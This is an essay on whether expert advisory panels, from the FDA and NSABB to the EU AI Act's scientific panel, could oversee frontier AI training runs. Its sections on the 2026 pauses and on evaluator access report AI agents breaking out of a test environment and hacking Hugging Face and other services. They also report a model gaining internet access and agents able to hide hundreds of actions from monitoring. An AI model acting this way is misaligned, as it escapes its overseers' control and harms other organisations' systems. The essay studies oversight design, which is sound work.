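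The strongest case is for mandatory referral. The reactor committee kept its role in licensing despite a hostile order because the role was required by statute, and the recombinant DNA committee lost most of its importance when NIH ended its mandatory role. Mandatory referral to the NSABB would have to specify which decisions must go to the board, such as any change in federal policy on dual-use research. The board could still be wrong or be overruled, but NIH could no longer leave it idle without delaying something the White House wanted.

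### Why agreement is weak evidence of influence

An agency that follows 88 per cent of its committees' votes may be obeying them, or it may have planned to do the same things anyway. Daval and colleagues consider both explanations possible and add a third, that the FDA might organise a committee to get the answer it wants.

The FDA has some room to choose friendly experts, because it can add temporary members for a particular meeting. Temporary members made up half of the participants between 2017 and 2021. Their majority view matched the FDA's later action in 87.5 per cent of meetings, compared with 80.7 per cent for permanent members. The gap could reflect the agency choosing friendly experts, but it is small enough to be due to chance, and temporary members may know more about the drug in question.

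The FDA also chooses most of the cases its committees review. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a research review, treats the fall in meetings as a sign that the agency is strategic about when it asks for outside advice. This makes the 88 per cent agreement rate hard to interpret. The rate suggests real influence if the FDA mostly consults about difficult drugs on which it has no firm view, but it means very little if the agency consults when it wants support for a decision it has already made. Telling these apart would require knowing what officials intended before each vote.

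The committees also differ in far more than five ways. The FDA and the NRC are regulators that must rule on particular products and reactors, and both have large technical staffs who can use detailed advice. The NSABB mostly advises on general policy, and the officials it advises may not need to decide anything that year. Nobody has added mandatory referral to a committee like the NSABB while keeping everything else the same, so any estimate of how it would affect the NSABB is a fairly well-informed guess.

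The ACIP case is better evidence than the percentages because officials clearly wanted to shorten the childhood vaccine schedule without consulting the committee. A court suspended the shorter schedule, largely because Congress had given the committee a role in setting the schedule.

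## What powers do expert panels on AI have today?

None of the main public panels of AI experts can approve or stop a frontier training run, meaning the training of a model at least as capable as the strongest existing ones. The panel with the most formal influence advises the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union. It can warn officials about a particular model, and they must then decide whether to act. Panels in the United States and at the United Nations have weaker powers, and the US government abolished one of the American panels in 2025.

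### Who sits on the EU's scientific panel

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules. The Commission appoints up to 60 experts after a public call for applications. They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. The members recommend a chair and vice-chair from among themselves for the Commission to appoint.

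Members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Grounds for dismissal include breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality. A member who only displeases the Commission should therefore keep their seat until the term ends, but might not be reappointed.

National governments had to approve the regulation, and they used that power to obtain national quotas. Each EU country, along with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have one to three experts on the panel if it has suitable applicants. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, doubted that states as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone who understood the most advanced models. He wanted the Commission to choose people outside the AI companies who had tested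 such models.

The final list includes one expert each from Malta and Cyprus. Another 11 people come from outside the quota countries, one fewer than the maximum, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The quotas therefore allowed foreign specialists but limited how many the Commission could choose.

### How a qualified alert works

The panel's main formal power is to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. *Article 90*, as published by the Commission, allows an alert when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk.

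The second ground depends partly on how much computation was used to train the model. The law presumes that a model is in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of calculation), according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Companies with models in this class must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements.

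Members can start preparing an alert without an assignment from the AI Office. A majority of the panel, or 31 members if all 60 seats are filled, must approve it. The alert must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. According to SpringLex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), the AI Office must process the alert within two weeks of receiving a complete version and either launch measures or close the case. Possible measures include demanding information from the company and testing the model.

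The Act's preamble suggests that an alert has more force than Article 90 gives it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* reproduces the preamble passage, in which alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But under Article 90 the Commission only "may" use its powers after an alert, and a preamble can't turn that into a duty. The panel can therefore force a decision but not an investigation. Officials also have some room to delay, because the two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and they can ask for more information before they decide.

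The Commission can investigate a company without an alert. It issued its first binding requests for information to AI companies on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and no alert is known to have prompted them. An alert would matter most if the AI Office had missed a danger or preferred not to confront a company.

In that situation, the members would be working partly unpaid, because the regulation provides pay for tasks that the AI Office requests but not for work that members begin themselves. Their alert might also stay out of public view. The panel's opinions and recommendations are normally public, except for trade secrets and confidential business information, which an alert about an unreleased model would probably contain. If officials closed the case, outsiders might never hear of it.

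### What the EU panel may see

The panel cannot demand documents from a company. The member in charge of a task, called the rapporteur, can ask the Commission to request them if at least a third of the panel supports this. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. It can refuse, for example because it doubts that the information would be secure.

If the company hands over the documents, only the rapporteur and the contributors to that task can read them. The regulation provides for two contributors, so three people might know what is in the company's test results, but an alert needs 31 votes. The other members would have to rely heavily on their colleagues' judgement. Specialists might accept this readily, but a member who knows little about the kind of risk involved could reasonably hesitate to accuse a large company on evidence they haven't seen.

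The Commission can also give individual panel members closer access to a model by appointing them to evaluate it on the Commission's behalf, but it decides when to do this and whom to choose.

### What the EU panel has done so far

The panel started late. In July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before the AI Office received its full investigative powers (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*). The Commission announced the members only on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, so there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten months of the year it was meant to cover.

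The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* records that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. Members also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, and whether models were becoming harder to monitor.

After that meeting, the panel contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. The panel met again on 23 November, and the AI Office invited members to suggest topics for future work.

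This is real influence, since companies can be fined for giving incorrect or misleading answers. But the AI Office wanted to ask these questions anyway and welcomed the panel's help. As of 25 November 2026, no qualified alert was publicly known, so there is no public evidence yet of how the Commission would treat a warning it didn't want.

### The US National AI Advisory Committee

The National AI Advisory Committee is much more like the NSABB. Congress required it in a 2020 law, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs it. Under NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), it must work "solely as an advisory body". The commerce secretary appoints 9 to 35 members, who usually have three-year terms but serve at the secretary's discretion. A NIST employee calls or approves the meetings and approves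 every agenda.

The committee has a broad remit, from American competitiveness and the workforce to progress toward artificial general intelligence. Its charter gives it no right to inspect a company's models or internal documents. It can comment on the state of the science, but it depends on what people choose to tell it about anything a company hasn't published.

On paper, the committee is harder to neglect than the NSABB. Its charter requires at least two meetings a year and a report to the president and Congress at least once every three years. Because the committee advises the president, its public reports should also be subject to the one-year deadline for a reply to Congress, which does not apply to the NSABB's reports. A short refusal would probably satisfy that requirement.

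It is unclear whether the committee still meets. The latest known appointments are from September 2024, when the Commerce Department named four members for three-year terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members* (2024). The charter runs until September 2028 unless someone ends or renews it sooner. Congress may rewrite the law behind the committee, since the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a document for a hearing that January, mentions plans to reauthorize it.

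### How the Homeland Security board ended

The Department of Homeland Security created its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and transport networks. The board lasted less than a year.

On 20 January 2025, the day the administration changed, the acting secretary of homeland security dismissed every member of the department's advisory committees. A spokesperson said the department would no longer tolerate committees that "push agendas" against its mission or the president's programme, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. In a letter posted by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), a senator accepted that every president has a right to his own advisers but called the dismissals "brash and shortsighted" because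 no replacements were ready.

The department then abolished the AI board itself and seven other bodies, effective 7 March. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), published six days later, refers to an executive order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy and gives no reason specific to AI.

No statute required the department to have the board, but the National AI Advisory Committee and the NSABB both have a statutory basis. By July 2026 the administration had terminated or suspended more than 100 advisory committees, according to NPR's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026).

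### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General recommends the panel's 40 members, and the Assembly appoints them. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate.

The panel assesses evidence for governments. It has no power over companies, and governments don't have to respond to its findings. It sent a preliminary report to all 193 member states in July 2026, before a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva. Ressa said the world "can no longer say we did not know" (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). That fairly describes what such a panel can achieve, because a public warning makes it harder for a government to claim ignorance later.

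The panel included findings in that report only if they had broad scientific support. This makes the findings hard to dismiss as one faction's opinion, but it could also keep out an early warning that experts still disagree about.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also work quite fast. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published a brief about the incident on 21 September. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had all been present: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it concluded that stopping this incident was no assurance that people could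 control more capable agents.

A fuller report is due in 2027, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. The UN panel described the institutions needed for independent assessments of AI as "embryonic". Bengio also sits on the EU panel, so if he becomes worried about a particular model, he could try to persuade 30 colleagues there to support an alert.

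### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls and audits: internal controls on models, a team to check that these controls work, outside audits, and oversight by company boards.

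Auditors named under the White House accord are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. An auditor inside a company could see far more than a government advisory committee. But the accord appears to have no legal force, so a company could probably ignore findings it disliked. No company is known to have named an auditor under the accord.

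On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will also take part, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). All of them are government officials, so this is not a panel of outside experts.

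Nothing released by 5 October gave the Force a role in enforcing the accord, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes. Clayton has said the Force will examine existing law and consider what Congress could do. Crowell & Moring expect a report within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027.

### Canada's proposed board

Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Three organisations, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to support it in an open letter, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It is unclear what powers the board would have or whether it would review training runs. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot bind them. If Canada has that model in mind, the board would be another advisory body.

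The letter's signatories also want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Verification would help the scientific panel, since one of its grounds for an alert depends on how much computation went into a model.

### The bodies compared

Bold type marks the two panels whose advice triggers a legal step. The EU panel's advice triggers a decision by the AI Office, and the American committee's advice triggers a reply to Congress.

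| Body | Who appoints it | Who sets its questions | What it may see | Who must answer | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU scientific panel** | European Commission | The Commission, but members can start alerts themselves | Company information, if the AI Office agrees to request it | The AI Office must act on an alert or close it | Met on 23 November 2026 |
| **US National AI Advisory Committee** | Commerce secretary | Charter sets the topics; a NIST official approves agendas | No special access | The president, within a year of a public report | Charter runs to 2028; unclear whether it meets |
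| Homeland Security AI board | Homeland Security secretary | Not known | No special access known | Nobody, as far as is known | Abolished in March 2025 |
| UN scientific panel | UN General Assembly | Broad mandate from the Assembly | No special access known | Nobody | Published a brief in September 2026 |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Probably the companies | The accord, in outline | Probably whatever the companies allow | Nobody, by law | None known to have been named |
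| Super Intelligence Force (officials only) | The president | The president | No special access known | Nobody, as far as is known | Report expected around February 2027 |

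## Would an advisory panel be enough for frontier training runs?

An advisory panel could improve a frontier training run if the developer was willing to make changes, but it could not stop a determined developer from starting one. The NSABB had no more power in 2011, yet the bird flu papers were delayed, most likely because HHS backed the board and the researchers depended on NIH for money. A private AI developer has no federal grant to lose and doesn't need an editor's permission to release a model.

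### How good is the comparison with pathogen research?

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, proposed treating research on powerful language models as dual-use research of concern. They rewrote the NSABB's seven categories of experiment to fit AI. The category for making a pathogen resist treatment or evade detection, for example, became one about models that behave in ways people can't predict or detect. Some of the translations are strained. Under the category for changing which hosts a virus can infect, they discuss how cheaply people can copy a model.

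They also saw the main problem with their proposal, which is that the US policies work through government funding, and the major AI developers don't rely on it. They still thought the label would have political value as a sign that governments took the risks seriously.

In *Catching bugs*, by contrast, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) look to the select agent programme, which also licenses privately funded laboratories. They note that most licensing systems apply when a company wants to sell or use a product. The select agent rules also cover research and development, so they are an unusual precedent for licensing AI training.

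*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) prefers a comparison with nuclear energy. Frontier training needs huge, expensive data centres and a steady supply of chips from a few manufacturers, so governments can concentrate on five to ten companies. Grinbaum and Adomaitis had rejected the nuclear comparison because uranium is scarce and language models were becoming cheap to build. The two positions are compatible, because a small team can often copy an older model cheaply but can't afford to train one at the frontier. A regulator would therefore have an easier job with frontier runs than with biology, where a dangerous experiment may need only one laboratory.

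The comparison with pathogens works best for accidents. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken out of a controlled test environment and also hacked four other services. A model can evidently do harm while its developer is still testing it, much as a virus can escape before anyone publishes a paper about it. A panel that first saw a model shortly before release would therefore be in the same position as the NSABB in 2011, when the government asked it about two manuscripts that NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* describes as "already submitted for publication".

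### What could take the place of grants and journals?

The US government can pressure developers without funding them. In June 2026 an executive order told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a system for developers to give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the process had no apparent legal basis in its first eight weeks. She thinks companies probably cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them.

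Over the same period, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. The order resembles the Dutch export licence that delayed Ron Fouchier's paper, and it shows that a government can take a private company's model out of use. It is less clear whether such an order could apply to a training run inside the company's own data centre. If it could, the official who issued it might take an advisory panel's warning seriously, as Dutch officials did with the NSABB's advice. But that official does not have to consult a panel, and the White House intends to keep the review system secret.

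The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is another candidate. The White House accord of September 2026 has no penalties and no supervising agency, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the FTC could punish companies that break their commitments, because they made them in public. The risk of punishment might make a company keep a specific promise, but it also gives the company a reason to make vaguer ones.

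Computing power may be the closest substitute for a grant. A developer needs chips and a data centre before starting a training run, much as a virologist needs NIH's money before starting an experiment. A law could forbid suppliers from providing these for a very large run until a panel had reviewed the run. Suppliers are unlikely to wait for a review voluntarily, since they profit from selling computing power.

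Frontier models have no obvious equivalent of *Science* and *Nature*. The bird flu papers needed an independent editor to publish them, whereas a developer can offer a model through its own website.

Biology has a similar gap in privately funded research. The 2025 executive order called for a separate strategy for such research, according to CITI Program. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) count this gap among the mistakes that AI policy should avoid. They want rules on the most dangerous biological training data to apply to all scientists.

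### How fast would a panel have to work?

The NSABB spent 40 days reviewing the bird flu manuscripts in 2011, and the public heard its advice nearly ten weeks after the manuscripts arrived, in the announcement covered by CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011). The ITPRB, the new panel for gain-of-function proposals, is supposed to take no more than 90 days. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the median time an AI model spends at the top of its capabilities index at about seven weeks. A 90-day review would last nearly twice that long, so a new model could take the lead before the review ended.

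That comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. The seven weeks measure how often the lead changes among all developers, and a single company probably plans its largest runs less often and further ahead. If it sent its plan early, the panel could do much of the review while engineers prepared the data and computers. But a company that had to wait would worry about rivals that didn't, so a deadline for all developers would be easier to accept than a delay for one.

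A drawback of early review is that the panel would have to judge a model that didn't exist yet. Anderson-Samways and Acharya describe a 2010 report by the National Research Council on whether regulators could predict a pathogen's dangerous traits from its genome. The Council concluded that they wouldn't be able to do this with enough certainty for many decades. Predicting what a model will be able to do before anyone trains it may be just as hard. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends assessing AI-enabled biological research before it begins and throughout, which is sensible for training runs as well.

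Some decisions would have to be made too quickly for any committee. Under the monitoring rules OpenAI introduced in August 2026, staff have 30 minutes after its system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

A pause in training can end before an advisory panel has time to report. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access in September, and resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause. A panel that started work when the pause began and took 40 days would have reported about four weeks after training restarted. A panel would do better to agree with developers in advance on what should make them stop training and what they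 must show before they restart.

### What would the panel see, and who could call it?

In 2011, NSABB members had the full manuscripts, which were written so that other scientists could repeat the work. A training plan is much less informative. To judge it, a panel would also need test results, details of the safeguards and conversations with the engineers, all of which the developer controls. Checking the developer's claims takes computing power and specialists, and private companies have most of both. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power is privately owned and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go into the private sector.

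OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let outside experts, called "embedded evaluators", work inside their companies. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says they will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to observe training and speak with staff. That is far more access than any government advisory committee gets. But Anthropic chose Accenture as its first evaluator and will pay for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the developer. They have a point, because Accenture could lose its joint business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation contract if it displeased the company.

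Voluntary access can still produce useful findings. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI's agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A panel with a right of access could go back and verify them.

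Someone also has to convene the panel. If only the developer can convene it, the developer will tend to ask for advice when it expects approval or has already decided. If only an agency can, the panel may sit idle for years, as the NSABB did.

A published threshold would avoid relying on either. De Mooy points out that export rules have long stated publicly how strong an encryption system or how fast a processor must be for them to apply, while the government's methods of assessment stayed secret. A rule for AI could require review of any training run above a certain amount of computation, which is easier to estimate in advance than how easily an altered virus will spread. Such a rule would also avoid the fault that Bloomfield and colleagues find in the policies on dual-use research, which ask scientists to decide whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated".

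Fixed thresholds go out of date, however. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found a similar problem in the select agent programme, whose list of known pathogens misses newly engineered ones. So a few panel members, or an evaluator inside the company, should also be able to call a meeting about a training run below the threshold.

### One training run, three panels

Suppose a developer plans to train a model that it expects to be much better than its predecessor at finding and exploiting software flaws. The developer's managers think their safeguards are adequate. If the experts on an outside panel saw the plan, they would want the developer to disconnect the training environment from the internet first, which would take two months.

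| Step | Panel that advises on request | Mandatory referral and published advice | Binding authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer finishes its plan | It can ignore the panel by not asking | It must submit the plan | It must apply for approval |
| The panel reviews the plan | Training can start in the meantime | The panel can delay the start until it reports or a deadline passes | The panel can delay the start until it decides |
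| The panel asks for the two-month change | The developer can ignore the advice, perhaps without anyone knowing | The developer can ignore the advice, but the public will know | The panel can stop the run until the developer makes the change |
| The model shows an unexpected ability during training | Only the developer can stop the run | Only the developer can stop it, unless the rules require a new referral | The panel can suspend its approval, if it finds out |

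If a panel advises only on request, the training run probably starts on schedule. A worried manager might ask for the panel's opinion and use it to win an argument inside the company. That would be a benefit, but the people most likely to ask are those who already have doubts.

Mandatory referral makes the company wait and then explain its decision. If it starts the training run without making the change the panel recommended, and a model later escapes, everyone will know that experts had warned it. Some boards of directors would make the change rather than take that risk. Others might decide that a two-month delay is the greater risk, especially if a rival is about to release a better model.

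This kind of panel also needs legal backing. The ITPRB can rely on mandatory referral because federal agencies control the grants, but a private developer could withhold its plan unless a law penalized it for doing so. The law would also have to specify who decides after the panel reports, because otherwise the developer would. If it gave an official the power to refuse permission, the panel would resemble the reactor safeguards committee, which advises a regulator with licensing power.

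A panel with binding authority can insist on the two months. The developer could still appeal to a court, lobby for friendlier members, move the run abroad or describe it as smaller than it is. It could also persuade the panel, perhaps correctly, that the change is unnecessary.

### What the pauses of 2026 show

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in the summer of 2026, although no panel or law is known to have required it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company also estimated that its new monitoring required about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models themselves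 used. In a post that month, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

These pauses are evidence that companies in a race will sometimes slow down voluntarily. They were expensive, and OpenAI paused again in September. The company has also promised to slow or stop whenever it finds that going ahead "would pose an unacceptable safety risk".

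But OpenAI decides what is unacceptable. It paused training in August after an attack on other companies' systems and after early evidence that its next model might have dangerous hacking abilities, while other research continued. The public also depended on the company to report what it was doing. OpenAI did not disclose until 23 October that it had restarted training on 1 October.

Anthropic's record shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A reasonable defence of the change is that if one careful developer stops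 and the others continue, a less careful company may build the same dangerous model. That reasoning supports a rule that binds all developers, since no company can promise that its rivals will pause.

Anthropic paused some of its work six months after dropping the pledge, so a short, partial pause after something had gone wrong did not require a formal promise. The events of the summer of 2026 did not test the harder case that the old pledge was meant for, in which a company stops development for as long as its safeguards are inadequate, even if a competitor overtakes it.

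The flu researchers' 2012 moratorium was stronger in one respect, because competing laboratories stopped together with NIH's support, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each set their own terms. An analysis from the Belfer Center calls AI governance "too dependent on voluntary restraint" and the companies' safety frameworks vulnerable to competitive pressure, which is a fair reading of the February change.

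### The case for a panel that only advises

A government can create an advisory panel quickly. HHS announced the NSABB less than five months after the Fink report, without a new law. Moving oversight of gain-of-function research out of the department that funds it would take an act of Congress, as Reason notes, and creating a board with power over private AI developers almost certainly would too. The Senate bill on risky research was still waiting for a vote about a year and a half after its introduction. But a new panel may be slow to start work. The NSABB took almost 16 months to hold its first meeting.

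Some developers want advice. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that a few makers of biological AI models chose not to train them on data about viruses, although they had no expert-backed guidance on which data was risky. A panel could supply that guidance even without the power to enforce it.

Bloomfield and colleagues cite evidence that leaving out data on viruses made two biological models worse at tasks involving viruses. In an experiment by some of the same researchers, further training on such data then improved one of the models. A developer who leaves the data out therefore achieves less if someone else can download both the model and the missing data. Bloomfield's group wants Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board that would write binding rules for new data of this kind and review the most worrying experiments itself.

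Some companies are also probably more candid with people who can't punish them. OpenAI let METR and Redwood look for weaknesses in its internal systems, and it might have been more guarded with a regulator that could suspend its training. But a company that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it after an embarrassing report. A regulator can also encourage candour, for instance by penalising only deliberate or reckless violations, as Snyder and colleagues propose for pathogen research.

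Perhaps the best reason to limit a panel to advice is that it will sometimes be wrong. *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (Undark, 2024) reports complaints from scientists that the review system for pathogen research was slow, opaque and restrictive, and that changing policies had delayed or discouraged even lower-risk studies of flu and coronaviruses. If a panel had the power to block training runs, a mistaken refusal could hold up an entire AI company. Large developers might also gain influence over a licensing board and use it to keep out smaller rivals, whereas everyone could ignore an advisory panel that came under the same influence.

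Two proposals would limit this damage. Bloomfield and colleagues would guarantee researchers a deadline and an appeal to a neutral body. Anderson-Samways and Acharya would require licences only for the highest-risk models, partly to avoid strengthening the leading companies' hold on the market. A captured advisory panel can also do harm, because a company can cite the panel's approval after ignoring better-informed critics.

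### The case for binding authority

The select agent programme offers some evidence that binding rules change behaviour. By 2016 it had suspended or revoked about ten organisations' permission to work with listed pathogens, at a time when about 300 were registered. By late 2021 it had also prevented about ten potentially hazardous experiments. Anderson-Samways and Acharya infer that some laboratories would otherwise have continued risky work. The figures show that some laboratories fell short even when they knew inspectors might come, but not how many accidents the programme prevented.

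An AI regulator might find it harder to hire such inspectors because private salaries are high. Part-time advisers are easier to recruit because they can keep their main jobs. This is a good reason for a regulator to have an advisory panel, but a weaker reason to have a panel instead of a regulator.

Hatheway argues that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. The FDA's drug advisory committees are a partial counterexample. A company that loses their vote usually faces a long delay, but only because the FDA can keep a drug off the market. An AI panel could have similar influence if it advised an official who could stop a training run.

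Developers may have an interest in binding rules too. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, published in The New Atlantis, describes virologists who had argued vehemently for the importance of their research and were then "completely sidelined" as the Trump administration prepared to ban some of it. AI companies that resist moderate rules now could likewise face much harsher ones after a disaster. This is only one case, though, and the dispute over the origins of Covid-19 might have led to a ban however strict earlier oversight had been.

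A company could also give an outside body binding power over itself without waiting for a law. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) recommends a body that can make some decisions binding on the company and require public replies to the rest of its advice. The body would choose its own members, and the company could not take back its funding. Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 as an independent check on its social media platforms, so they are naturally inclined to think well of the model. A social media company also loses far less when it is overruled about a post than an AI company would if it had to stop a frontier training run. The arrangement would be most useful if the company could not cancel it when a competitor pulled ahead.
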